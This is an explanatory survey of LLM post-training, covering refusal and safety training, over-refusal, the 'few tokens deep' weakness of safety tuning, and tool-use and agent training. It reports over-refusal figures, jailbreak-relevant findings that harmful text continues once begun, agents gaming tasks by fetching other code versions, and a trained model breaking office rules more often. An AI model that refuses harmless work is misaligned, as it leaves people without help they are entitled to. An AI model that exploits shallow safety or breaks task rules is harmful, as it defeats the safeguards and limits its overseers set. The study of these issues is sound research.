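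The model's refusals depended partly on how a request was phrased. Training it to refuse harmful requests phrased as questions reduced harmful responses to instructions less than training it to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions. Developers therefore need examples that vary in form as well as subject.

### Rewards for safe answers

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own answers for safety. The grader may be a set of fixed rules or another model with a written rubric. OpenAI's rule-based rewards divide a policy into clauses and give feedback on each one, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*.

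Suppose the prompt asks for a message that will frighten a former flatmate into repaying a loan. The rubric gives nothing to an answer that contains a threat. Any other answer gets half a point for declining to threaten and another half for doing so without a lecture. The model makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A threatening message | 0 | −1.41 |
| A refusal with a lecture on intimidation | 0.5 | 0 |
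| Another refusal with a lecture | 0.5 | 0 |
| A one-sentence refusal, with an offer to draft a firm request for payment | 1 | +1.41 |

GRPO uses the mean reward, 0.5, and the standard deviation, 0.354, to compute the advantages in the last column. Training makes the threat less likely and the last answer, the target, more likely. The lecturing refusals have an advantage of zero, so training doesn't push them in either direction until the model's other attempts improve and raise the mean.

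If a model is rewarded only for safety, it can get the maximum reward by refusing every request. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, guard against this by mixing in harmless prompts and rewarding the model for being helpful on them.

### Training on a written policy

A model that learns only from refusals or scores has to infer the policy behind them. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write the policy down and a model applies it in place of human raters. However, according to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), this method uses the written principles only to produce training labels, and the model being trained never learns the text itself.

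Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for its o-series reasoning models, teaches the text as well. OpenAI describes these steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Sort safety-related prompts into categories. Put the policy for the right category in front of each prompt, and have the model write out its reasoning and an answer.
3. Discard examples that score poorly with a judge model that can see the policy.
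4. Delete the policy from the prompts and run SFT on the remaining reasoning and answers.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a judge that can see the policy.

The model learns the policy mainly in the fourth step, where it has to reproduce reasoning that refers to a policy no longer in its prompt, so it must store the policy's content in its weights. Nobody has to write the reasoning or answers by hand, and the developer doesn't have to include a long policy in every later prompt.

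*STAR-1* (2025), an open version of the method with about 1,000 examples, has a policy for each of eight categories of harm, with an objective and rules for responding. One prompt asks how to write a deceptive email to steal banking details, which falls under privacy and personal data. The target is reasoning that applies the rules for that category, followed by an answer consistent with them, in this case a refusal. Other researchers use a strong reasoning model to teach a weaker one. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, so the choice of teacher affects the student's training data.

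OpenAI found that o1 refused more harmful requests and answered more harmless ones than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is good evidence that the two goals need not conflict, but weaker evidence for o1's safety training method, because o1 also differed from those models in many other ways.

Kim and Kumar doubt that reasoning always does what it appears to do. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In most cases the reasoning stayed safe throughout and never explored the harmful reading of the request. When the reasoning turned harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. They call such reasoning a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model had already made. Harmful prompts are the easy cases, though, and a model may need little deliberation to refuse them, so the results are weaker evidence of how these models handle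 ambiguous requests.

### Rewarding the safest useful answer

Some requests have both innocent and dangerous uses. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of a question about the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse. The question showed no ill intent, so o3 gave full specifications.

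For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completions, which judge the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The SFT stage follows deliberative alignment but teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores helpfulness h and another scores safety s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

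r = h × s

An answer can count as helpful either by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests, for instance with a good alternative. GPT-5's answer to the firework question withheld the figures. It pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. Some invented scores show how the reward favours this sort of answer:

| Answer | h | s | h × s |
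|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General guidance with a few restricted details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| No specifications, but standards and a checklist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Multiplying the scores matters because adding them would give the full specifications 0.9 and the bare refusal 1.1, so a dangerous answer would score nearly as well as a safe one.

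OpenAI also changed its rules on wrongdoing, which used to depend on whether the user wanted advice or instructions and now depend on whether an answer would make harm materially easier to carry out. The model may now answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

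To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with both good and bad uses. It was about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious requests, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

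Part of that last gain comes from the scale, which by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest score. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy are a better check. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other's.

When safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, those answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models are from different generations, so safety training may not account for the whole difference.

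Academic work has moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of post-training research that encourages models to offer explanations and safer alternatives, though its own method keeps a firm boundary for refusals and is meant to make them more constructive.

In technical reports from 2026, developers treat safety as one part of a larger recipe, as NVIDIA did in its mixed SFT stage. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) has separate headings for reinforcement learning on agent tasks and on other tasks, but none for safety. An outline of a model's training stages may therefore reveal little about how its developer handled harmful requests.

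### Counting wrong refusals

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, is a typical victim. Such requests are a small part of what people ask, but so are harmful ones. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests:

| Type of request | Number | Share refused | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
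| Harmful | 100 | 98% | 98 |
| Harmless lookalike | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| Other harmless | 9,600 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.58% | 158 |

Of the 158 refusals, 60 (38%) are wrong, but those 60 are only 0.6% of the 9,900 harmless requests. A developer could truthfully report the model's rate of wrong refusals as 20%, 38% or 0.6%, depending on the denominator.

The 38% also depends on the mix of requests. If only 10 of the requests were harmful and the lookalikes stayed at 300, the model would refuse about 70 requests, and 86% of those refusals would be wrong. The same model can therefore seem sensible to a company that gets many harmful requests and far too cautious to a hospital that gets few.

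Most published tests measure only how often a model refuses safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts of this kind, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists four larger sets, which researchers built mainly with language models: OKTest with 300 prompts, CoCoNot with 379, a version of OR-Bench with 1,319 and PHTest with 3,269. These sets concentrate difficult cases, so a model that refuses 20% of the prompts in one of them does not necessarily refuse 20% of users' requests.

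Many studies detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method is easy to apply, but it can misclassify partial answers. GPT-5's reply about fireworks, for example, began with an apology and then gave useful guidance, so a phrase search could count it as an outright refusal. Xue and colleagues, who use such a search, acknowledge that it may miss these distinctions.

### Why refusals spread

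When Bianchi and colleagues included 2,000 safety examples in LLaMA's training data, the model refused or otherwise mishandled more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest.

Lu and colleagues explain this by how training on one prompt affects another. After a training step on a harmful prompt x with a refusal as its target, the probability of refusing some other prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to their similarity:

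change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K is large when the model's outputs for the two prompts depend on its weights in similar ways, so that an update for one prompt also changes its output for the other. The researchers repeated the 2023 recipe on three newer models and estimated K for small samples of prompts. By this measure, harmful prompts and their lookalikes were similar at the start and remained so throughout SFT, so training a model to refuse a harmful prompt also partly trained it to refuse the lookalikes. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts temporarily reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

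Xue and colleagues look at what the prompts have in common and identify harmless cues that they call refusal triggers. A harmful training example usually contains much innocent language as well. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes "Can you help me" and "create a video", and SFT teaches the model to associate those phrases with refusal, along with the fraud.

To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and leave the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. Before safety tuning, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, declined 4% of these cleaned requests. After SFT on refusals alone, it declined all of them. With generic harmless data in the mixture and α at 0.2, it declined 71% of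 them, and 45% of looser rewrites that dropped many of the original details. The closer a harmless request was to the training examples, the more likely the model was to refuse it, as both explanations predict.

### Matched harmless examples

If generic harmless data is too far from the triggers to protect them, closer data should work better. Xue and colleagues therefore used 248 cleaned requests, each with a helpful answer, as the harmless part of the training data, and compared this with using about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The table averages their results for Llama 3 over five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones. "Attack success" is the share of harmful requests that got a response without a refusal phrase.

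| Training of Llama 3 | Harmless prompts refused | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| SFT with generic examples | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| SFT with matched examples | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| RLVR with generic examples | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| RLVR with matched examples | 16.2% | 13.3% |

The matched examples prevented most of the wrong refusals with roughly a ninetieth of the data. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model refused 95.75% of questions after SFT with generic data and 0.99% after SFT with matched data. The improvement was smaller on a hard set from OR-Bench, where refusals fell from 99.85% to 59.21%.

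With SFT, Xue and colleagues' method raised refusals on all five harmless sets, from 6.5% to 28.5% on average, which contradicts their statement that it brings refusals below the level of the original model. Matched data gave a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones than generic data did, but more harmful requests got through. With RLVR, the average attack success rate was more than four times as high as with generic data.

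The comparison may also overstate the method's benefit. The model used for comparison refuses nearly all grade-school maths questions, which is a severe failure, and Bianchi and colleagues saw nothing similar with a comparable mixture of refusals and Alpaca instructions. A further test is more convincing because it varies how close the harmless examples are to the harmful ones. Replacing the matched examples with looser rewrites raised refusals on a set of ordinary requests from 21% to 55%, and the loosest rewrites raised them to 60%. Attack success on one harmful set fell from 8% to between 3% and 4%.

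Before refusal training, Lu and colleagues use 250 lookalikes and 500 harmful prompts to train the model's earlier layers to represent the two groups differently, while keeping its later layers fixed. They then apply ordinary SFT with refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised the share of OR-Bench prompts answered from 34% to 71%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 95% to 94%. Llama-3-8B improved from 59% to 85% on OR-Bench. However, its score on OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge, fell from 45% to 39%, so separating the prompts evidently disturbed other things the model had learned.

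### Training at the boundary

Some developers need a model to answer some requests on a topic and refuse others. A civics tutor, for example, should explain how an election works but perhaps refuse to write propaganda about it. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) used this case to test training on pairs of similar requests, where the model should answer one and refuse the other.

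In one study, researchers first trained Qwen3-8B only to refuse manipulative political requests. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and its rate of unsafe responses on three general tests of harmfulness fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%, so much of the apparent gain in general safety could have come from refusing anything that looked suspicious.

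The researchers then wrote harmless counterparts to harmful training prompts, on the same topic but with a different purpose, and added 4,986 of them to the data. They used ordinary SFT on refusals for the harmful prompts, but trained the model to keep its original token probabilities from before safety tuning on the harmless ones, which amounts to distillation from the model's earlier version.

In a test on 1,539 new pairs, wrong refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and correct refusals fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model answered 443 more of the harmless prompts and 64 more of the harmful ones. At these rates, it would wrongly refuse about 12 of the 10,000 requests in the earlier example instead of 99, and it would answer four more harmful requests. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on the harm, and a developer might accept it for campaign slogans but not for weapons.

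The source of the harmless answers also mattered. In a separate comparison, the researchers replaced another model's answers with answers that Qwen3-8B wrote itself and a guard model checked. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but unsafe responses rose modestly. The two datasets were not perfectly matched, however, and the main results cover one topic and one model.

### Competing rewards

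Kim and Kumar approach the problem through the model's reasoning. Their idea is that a model can tell an ambiguous request from a harmful one more reliably if it thinks through what the harmful reading would involve. On harmful prompts they therefore give the reasoning and the answer opposite rewards:

reward for reasoning = harm score of the reasoning, up to a maximum of 0.3

reward for answer = 1 − harm score of the answer

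An automatic moderation system gives the model's reasoning and answer separate harm scores from 0 to 1. If the reasoning scores 0.5 and the answer 0.02, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.98. On harmless prompts, the model receives a reward for helpfulness instead.

When the researchers added the two rewards and applied the total to every token, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. They then calculated separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, so that the first reward affected only the reasoning tokens and the second only the answer tokens. Harmful reasoning still increased, but it levelled off, and the answers stayed safe.

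The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer. The same starting model scored 0.892 when trained with only a safety reward on harmful prompts, and 0.910 when the two rewards were added. The measure is a quadratic mean, √((safety² + compliance²)/2), which is a strange choice because it favours uneven scores. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, slightly more than one that scored 70% on both safety and compliance. The ranking would be easier to trust if the two components were reported separately.

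This training is designed to produce reasoning that may contain information withheld from the answer, so a developer would also have to hide the reasoning from users.

### Is safety tuning only a few tokens deep?

The best-known criticism of safety tuning is that it mainly teaches a model to begin its response with a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues make this argument in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

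When researchers began a base model's responses with the opening words of a refusal, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The model had no safety tuning, but it had already learned in pre-training that text which begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety tuning could therefore achieve most of its visible effect by changing the first few words of a response.

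Qi and colleagues used KL divergence to compare safety-tuned and base models token by token on harmful answers. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Once such a model has started a harmful answer, little stops it from continuing. The same weakness may help explain why later fine-tuning can undo safety tuning so quickly.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning both encourage a model to refuse at the start of an answer, but not to stop partway through a harmful one. People who write SFT examples do not normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces harmful beginnings, so it cannot learn to recover from them.

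Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. In SFT, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. If a later word has a probability of 0.95 because the refusal is under way, the push is only 0.05. Their proof assumes that later probabilities come close to 1. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but the researchers describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so the argument explains why SFT would affect later tokens less, but not why it would have no effect on them.

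Developers can change how far into a response safety tuning has an effect. Qi and colleagues trained a model on responses that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. This extended the effect to later tokens and made the model more robust to some attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead trains in stages, and measures how much safety tuning lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with staged training. In natural logarithms, those figures mean that a typical token became about 27 and 8,100 times less likely, respectively, so even the baseline had a considerable effect well past the opening.

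Training a model to assess a request before answering also changes where safety training has its effect. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the differences between the models before and after safety training spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision on how to respond and then faded. The safety of the reply still depended heavily on that decision, but the decision was now based on an assessment instead of a habitual first phrase.

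*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that safety tuning may leave a model able to recognise that its answer has gone wrong without making it stop. The study inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn partway through a response and examined the model's internal state at those points. Signs that the model recognised harmful content were clearer at markers placed later in the response, and much weaker at the ordinary tokens around the markers.

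Lyu and colleagues therefore propose training a model to return to a safe answer from harmful text at any point in a response. They consider depth the wrong target because a long refusal protects a model only while the model keeps refusing. Their first version of this training, which they present as a starting point, improved robustness in their tests.

The original criticism is well supported for the models that Qi and colleagues measured, which were chat models with about 7 billion weights that strongly tended to open with the same few phrases. It applies less directly to models that reason about a policy first, or to safe-completions, where the reward depends on the whole answer and an opening apology adds little to it. To find out whether a newer model has the same weakness, a developer would have to repeat the token-by-token comparison, because a model can have a high refusal rate with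 or without the weakness.

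## Tool-use training

Tool-use training is post-training that teaches a model to call outside software and act on what it returns. Safety tuning mostly shapes single replies, but a model that uses tools may take hundreds of steps before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Developers still rely on supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but apply them to trajectories in which much of the text comes from other programs.

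### What a tool call consists of

A language model only produces text, so it can't search the web or run a program on its own. A tool call works as follows:

1. The prompt describes the available tools, with each one's name, purpose and arguments.
2. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments.
3. Outside software detects the request, runs the tool and inserts the result into the text. The model continues from there.

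The exact format is a matter of convention. *Agentic-Ideation* (2026), which trains a model to propose research ideas, puts the tool descriptions in the system prompt. The model writes each query inside a pair of tags named after the tool. Separate pairs of tags enclose each result and the final answer.

Toolformer, which researchers at Meta described in 2023, was an early model trained to use tools. It learned from ordinary text with inserted calls to tools such as a calculator or a search engine. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict. Current models learn from whole tasks, with many calls in a row.

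In *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training software-engineering agents, such a task has a description and a starting environment, for example a project's files. In each turn, the model writes reasoning and a sequence of calls, and the software runs the calls. The state after a turn consists of the environment as the calls left it and the text that the harness has kept for the model to read. A verifier scores the attempt.

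### The trained skill and the harness

The model chooses a tool, writes a valid request, interprets the result and decides when to stop. All of this depends on the weights, so training can improve it. The harness describes the tools, runs the calls and controls how much of the history the model sees. Xiaomi gave its coding model a deliberately plain harness with three tools, for running commands, replacing text in a file and finishing. The short system prompt prescribed no workflow, leaving the model to develop one during training.

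Xiaomi raised MiMo-V2-Flash's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 45.4% to 58.3% without further training, by having the harness discard accumulated tool history.

The benefit of training can also depend on whether the model has its tools when tested. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts using Python and a cropping tool. The model learned to measure charts with code, and its accuracy on Chartography, a chart-reading test, rose by 11.2 points with the tools and by 0.2 points without them.

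### Which tokens the model learns from

SFT on a trajectory uses the same loss as before, with a weight m for each token:

loss = −[m₁ log π(y₁ | x) + m₂ log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Each token's weight in the training loss is 1 if the model should learn to write it and 0 if a tool returned it. Developers call this masking the loss.

Suppose a user asks how many lines the file log.txt has. The model runs the line-counting command "wc -l", the tool returns a count, and the model reports it. In the table, each word or marker counts as one token, and the probabilities are invented.

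| Token | Written by | Weight | Probability | −log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wc | Model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| -l | Model | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| log.txt | Model | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| End-of-call marker | Model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 214 | Tool | 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| log.txt | Tool | 0 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 214 | Model | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| lines | Model | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| End-of-answer marker | Model | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

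With the mask, the loss is 2.15. Without it, the loss would be 9.28, and the tool's two tokens would account for more than three quarters of that. Training would most strongly raise the probability of the first "214", a number the model couldn't have known before running the command. At best, the model would learn what such results usually look like, and at worst it would learn to write a plausible result itself instead of waiting for the real one. A harness can stop the model after each call, but the model would still have the habit.

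The model still reads the masked tokens. It can give the second "214" a probability of 0.9 only because the first one is already in the text.

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), on research agents, treats a trajectory as a conversation in which tool results replace the user's messages. The model learns to write the reasoning and tool call that come next. Developers can also mask some of the model's own replies. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes chat conversations in which some earlier replies are deliberately mediocre and only the last reply counts in training. The model therefore learns to recover from weak replies without learning to imitate them.

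Reinforcement learning needs the mask too, because rewarding or penalising a token makes sense only if the model chose it.

### Imitating recorded attempts

Developers usually collect trajectories for SFT by having a strong teacher model attempt many tasks in a harness and recording everything. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes about 370,000 conversations in which DeepSeek-V3.2 issued commands in a live terminal. For research tasks, NVIDIA used about 21,700 trajectories from a public collection whose creators had built an offline browser over 15 million documents. It also obtained harder questions, each requiring 50 to 100 searches, from data vendors.

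Raw trajectories contain many faults, even when a strong model wrote them. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* lists repetition, wrong tool names, arguments that software cannot read, calls to tools that don't exist and failure to retry after an error. An attempt can also succeed in a way that nobody would want a student to copy. For bug fixing, NVIDIA therefore examines each trajectory for signs of bad practice, including:

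- no valid submission at the end
- commands that fetch other versions of the code
- endless alternation between editing and testing
- long exploration with few edits
- many malformed calls
- debugging code left in the final version
- edits without any test run

Some trajectories contain information that the student model won't have when it is used. *Agentic-Ideation* generates its data with a system guided by an "oracle", but leaves this guidance and the private reasoning that goes with it out of the training text, so the student has to learn to explore.

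Tool use also depends on the rest of the SFT data. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, found that training on agent data alone made the model worse at interacting with tools. Mixing in general instructions worked much better, apparently because tool use also requires step-by-step reasoning and close attention to constraints.

### OpenThoughts-Agent, a supervised recipe

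*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of trajectory SFT. It reports more than 100 controlled experiments. In a typical experiment, the researchers changed one choice, generated 10,000 trajectories, trained Qwen3-8B on them and tested the resulting model on three benchmarks of coding and terminal work.

The source of the training tasks mattered most. Across 95 sources, scores ranged from 0% to 32.3% on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real Python projects. Synthetic bug reports helped most with bug fixing, while questions from a computer-help forum helped most with terminal work. A mixture of the four best sources did well on both.

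GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest benchmark scores of the five teachers tested, but students trained on its trajectories averaged 11.9%, compared with 18.2% for students of GLM-4.7, an older and weaker model. Students also learned more from longer trajectories. Dropping trajectories with fewer than five turns worked better than dropping attempts that had timed out, and the advantage remained when Raoof and colleagues equalised the number of training tokens. A very capable teacher may finish too quickly to show a student the intermediate steps, which would explain both findings, though the experiments don't test this directly.

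Collecting more attempts at the same tasks stopped raising scores somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories. Scores kept rising when the researchers instead rewrote 997 questions from one of the sources into more than 21,000 versions. The underlying problems were the same, so varying the wording was enough to produce further gains. Rewriting had brought no reliable benefit at 10,000 trajectories.

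The final dataset has 100,000 trajectories. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen3-32B before and after SFT on this data, and for Nemotron-Terminal-32B, an earlier open model trained on 264,000 examples.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | OpenThoughts-Agent | Nemotron-Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5 | 26.2 | 25.1 |
| Aider Polyglot | 28.9 | 32.4 | 24.9 |
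| BFCL-Parity | 68.3 | 85.9 | 69.1 |
| MedAgentBench | 6.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 |
| GAIA-127 | 9.7 | 23.6 | 22.3 |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal | 9.3 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Average | 22.8 | 44.8 | 40.9 |

The researchers did not use the last five benchmarks while designing the recipe, so the gains there are good evidence that the skill carries over. Two of the largest gains were in medicine and finance, although the training tasks came from bug reports, Linux questions and questions about a cryptocurrency. The model presumably learned little medicine and more likely improved because it learned to operate a harness, which Qwen3-32B could barely do before.

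### Reinforcement learning in environments

Reinforcement learning for tool use takes place in a training environment, which combines a task, the software it requires and a way of scoring the outcome. Each attempt usually runs in a container, an isolated copy of a computer's files and programs, so thousands can run at once without interfering with one another.

Xiaomi assembled the following tasks for MiMo-V2-Flash:

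| Type of agent | Tasks | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 90,000 | Real | Real |
| Code | 30,000 | Real | Synthetic |
| Search | 150,000 | Real | Synthetic |
| General | 50,000 | Synthetic | Synthetic |

Many of the code tasks come from problems users reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model reads and edits the project's files, runs commands and submits a change, and unit tests determine the reward. Building the containers for these tasks takes a lot of work. Xiaomi automated it for eight programming languages, with a 70% success rate, and ran more than 10,000 containers at a time.

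Other tasks need different checks. For search, Xiaomi built questions by following a chain of facts from a person or thing to a known answer, and made them harder by lengthening the chain or obscuring details. For web development, software opened each generated page in a browser and recorded a video, which a vision model scored for appearance and function.

Scores on two bug-fixing benchmarks rose well above those of the SFT model as code training progressed through about 120,000 environments. On SWE-bench Verified, Xiaomi's best specialist reached 74.2%, compared with 67.8% for the general model before it learned from the specialists. Code training also improved results on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Xiaomi attributes this to transferable problem-solving skill, which is plausible, but showing that tool use caused the gains would require a comparison run with equal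 compute on non-agent tasks.

The benefit can vary a lot between tasks. After SFT, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with a single stage of RLVR on many kinds of task. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the model's score rose from 55.7% to 82.7% on a test of customer-service conversations with tools and from 14.3% to 31.0% on BrowseComp, but only from 63.5% to 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

### How capable the model must be at the start

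A group of attempts that all fail teaches a model nothing under GRPO, and long tasks make this more likely. Raoof and colleagues tested the problem on Qwen3-8B, giving the percentage of tasks solved:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| SFT only | 23.7 | 6.7 |
| The same SFT, then reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 13.5 |

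The best tasks for this reinforcement learning were short programming problems that required a single Python function. Training on them made the model better at fixing bugs in large projects, even though the problems didn't involve searching through such projects. The researchers chose this source of tasks from eight by comparing scores on the same benchmarks they used to measure the gain, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

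The two-stage model averaged 27.9% across all seven benchmarks, compared with 27.4% for a model of the same size trained with SFT on 100,000 trajectories. The two-stage model used only about 15,000 training examples, but it scored 31.9% on the full SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.9% for the SFT model.

A stronger starting model may not need SFT before reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) began reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 from a model with no previous exposure to reasoning traces, and trained one of its three specialists for coding and tool use. Pre-training and mid-training had already given the starting model broad knowledge. Mid-training can also include agent data, as it did in NVIDIA's case.

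### NVIDIA's software-engineering teacher

NVIDIA addressed the small gain in bug fixing by training a separate specialist, whose skills the main model would later learn through distillation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes three stages:

1. SFT on a mixture of agent data.
2. PivotRL, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a single step of a task instead of completing all of it.
3. Reinforcement learning on complete tasks, with up to 200 turns and 192,000 tokens per attempt.

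In the third stage, the model edits a project's code and receives a reward of 1 or 0 based on hidden tests. One number is a crude signal for a whole attempt, so NVIDIA made several corrections.

The first concerns attempts that run out of turns or time. They fail the tests even if the model was working sensibly, and GRPO would then penalise the whole attempt. NVIDIA masks the loss on these attempts so that they neither reward nor penalise the model, but then nothing discourages it from being slow.

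The second correction applies to malformed reasoning and tool calls. If a model writes a malformed call, tries again and eventually passes, GRPO rewards the malformed call along with the rest of the output. NVIDIA instead assigns a negative advantage to the malformed tokens, whatever the final result.

NVIDIA also removed the reference solution from the project's history, where the model could have found it. The resulting specialist model scored 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 65.8% for the general model after RLVR. The specialist also had its own SFT data, so these corrections account for only part of the difference.

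### Five sets of expert-built tasks

Most recipes mix many datasets, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributes. Mehta and Chen, of the data company Surge AI, trained Nemotron 3.5 Super separately on each of five datasets. They used only reinforcement learning, without SFT, example trajectories or a drift penalty. Each run trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model while its original weights stay fixed.

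The study starts from what it calls the base model, but this model already solved 86.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, a demanding coding test. It was evidently NVIDIA's finished release, which had been through SFT and other post-training. The study therefore shows what reinforcement learning can add to a post-trained model, but it does not show that one can skip SFT.

| Training tasks | Reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
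|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to real software projects | All hidden tests pass | SWE-bench Pro V2 | 86.9% | 92.1% |
| Office work in a simulated company | Requirements met, less a penalty for forbidden changes | AutomationBench | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| Requests with many constraints | Criteria met, plus a bonus | MultiChallenge | 58.3% | 66.6% |
| Questions about professional charts | Correct answer | Chartography | 39.4% | 50.6% |
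| Questions about PDF documents | Criteria met, plus a bonus | GDP.pdf | 10.4% | 24.2% |

The bonus in two of the rewards makes completeness valuable. If c is the share of criteria met, and a is 1 when the response meets all of them and 0 otherwise, then

reward = (c + 0.5a) / 1.5

An answer that meets nine of ten criteria scores 0.6 and one that meets all ten scores 1, so meeting the last criterion adds 0.4 and meeting each of the others adds less than 0.07.

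Mehta and Chen also compared the model's attempts before and after training. In one AutomationBench task, the model had to send account statements to clients according to the company's usual policy. The original model never opened the inbox, where a message set a minimum balance, and it sent a statement to a client whose balance was below that minimum. After training on office work, the model read the message first and sent only the correct statement. The share of all tasks in which it opened neither the inbox nor Slack, a workplace chat program, fell from 74.3% to 41.2%.

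Some of what the models learned carried over to unfamiliar work. The model trained on PDF questions had never used office software, but its AutomationBench score rose by 8.0 points because it more often looked for the data it needed. However, it broke at least one rule in 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7%. The model trained on office work broke rules less often than before. Its reward had penalized forbidden changes, while the PDF reward only checked answers, which probably explains the difference.

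The coding gains were less general. Performance on SWE-bench Verified did not improve, and the gain of 4.7 points on DeepSWE could be due to chance.

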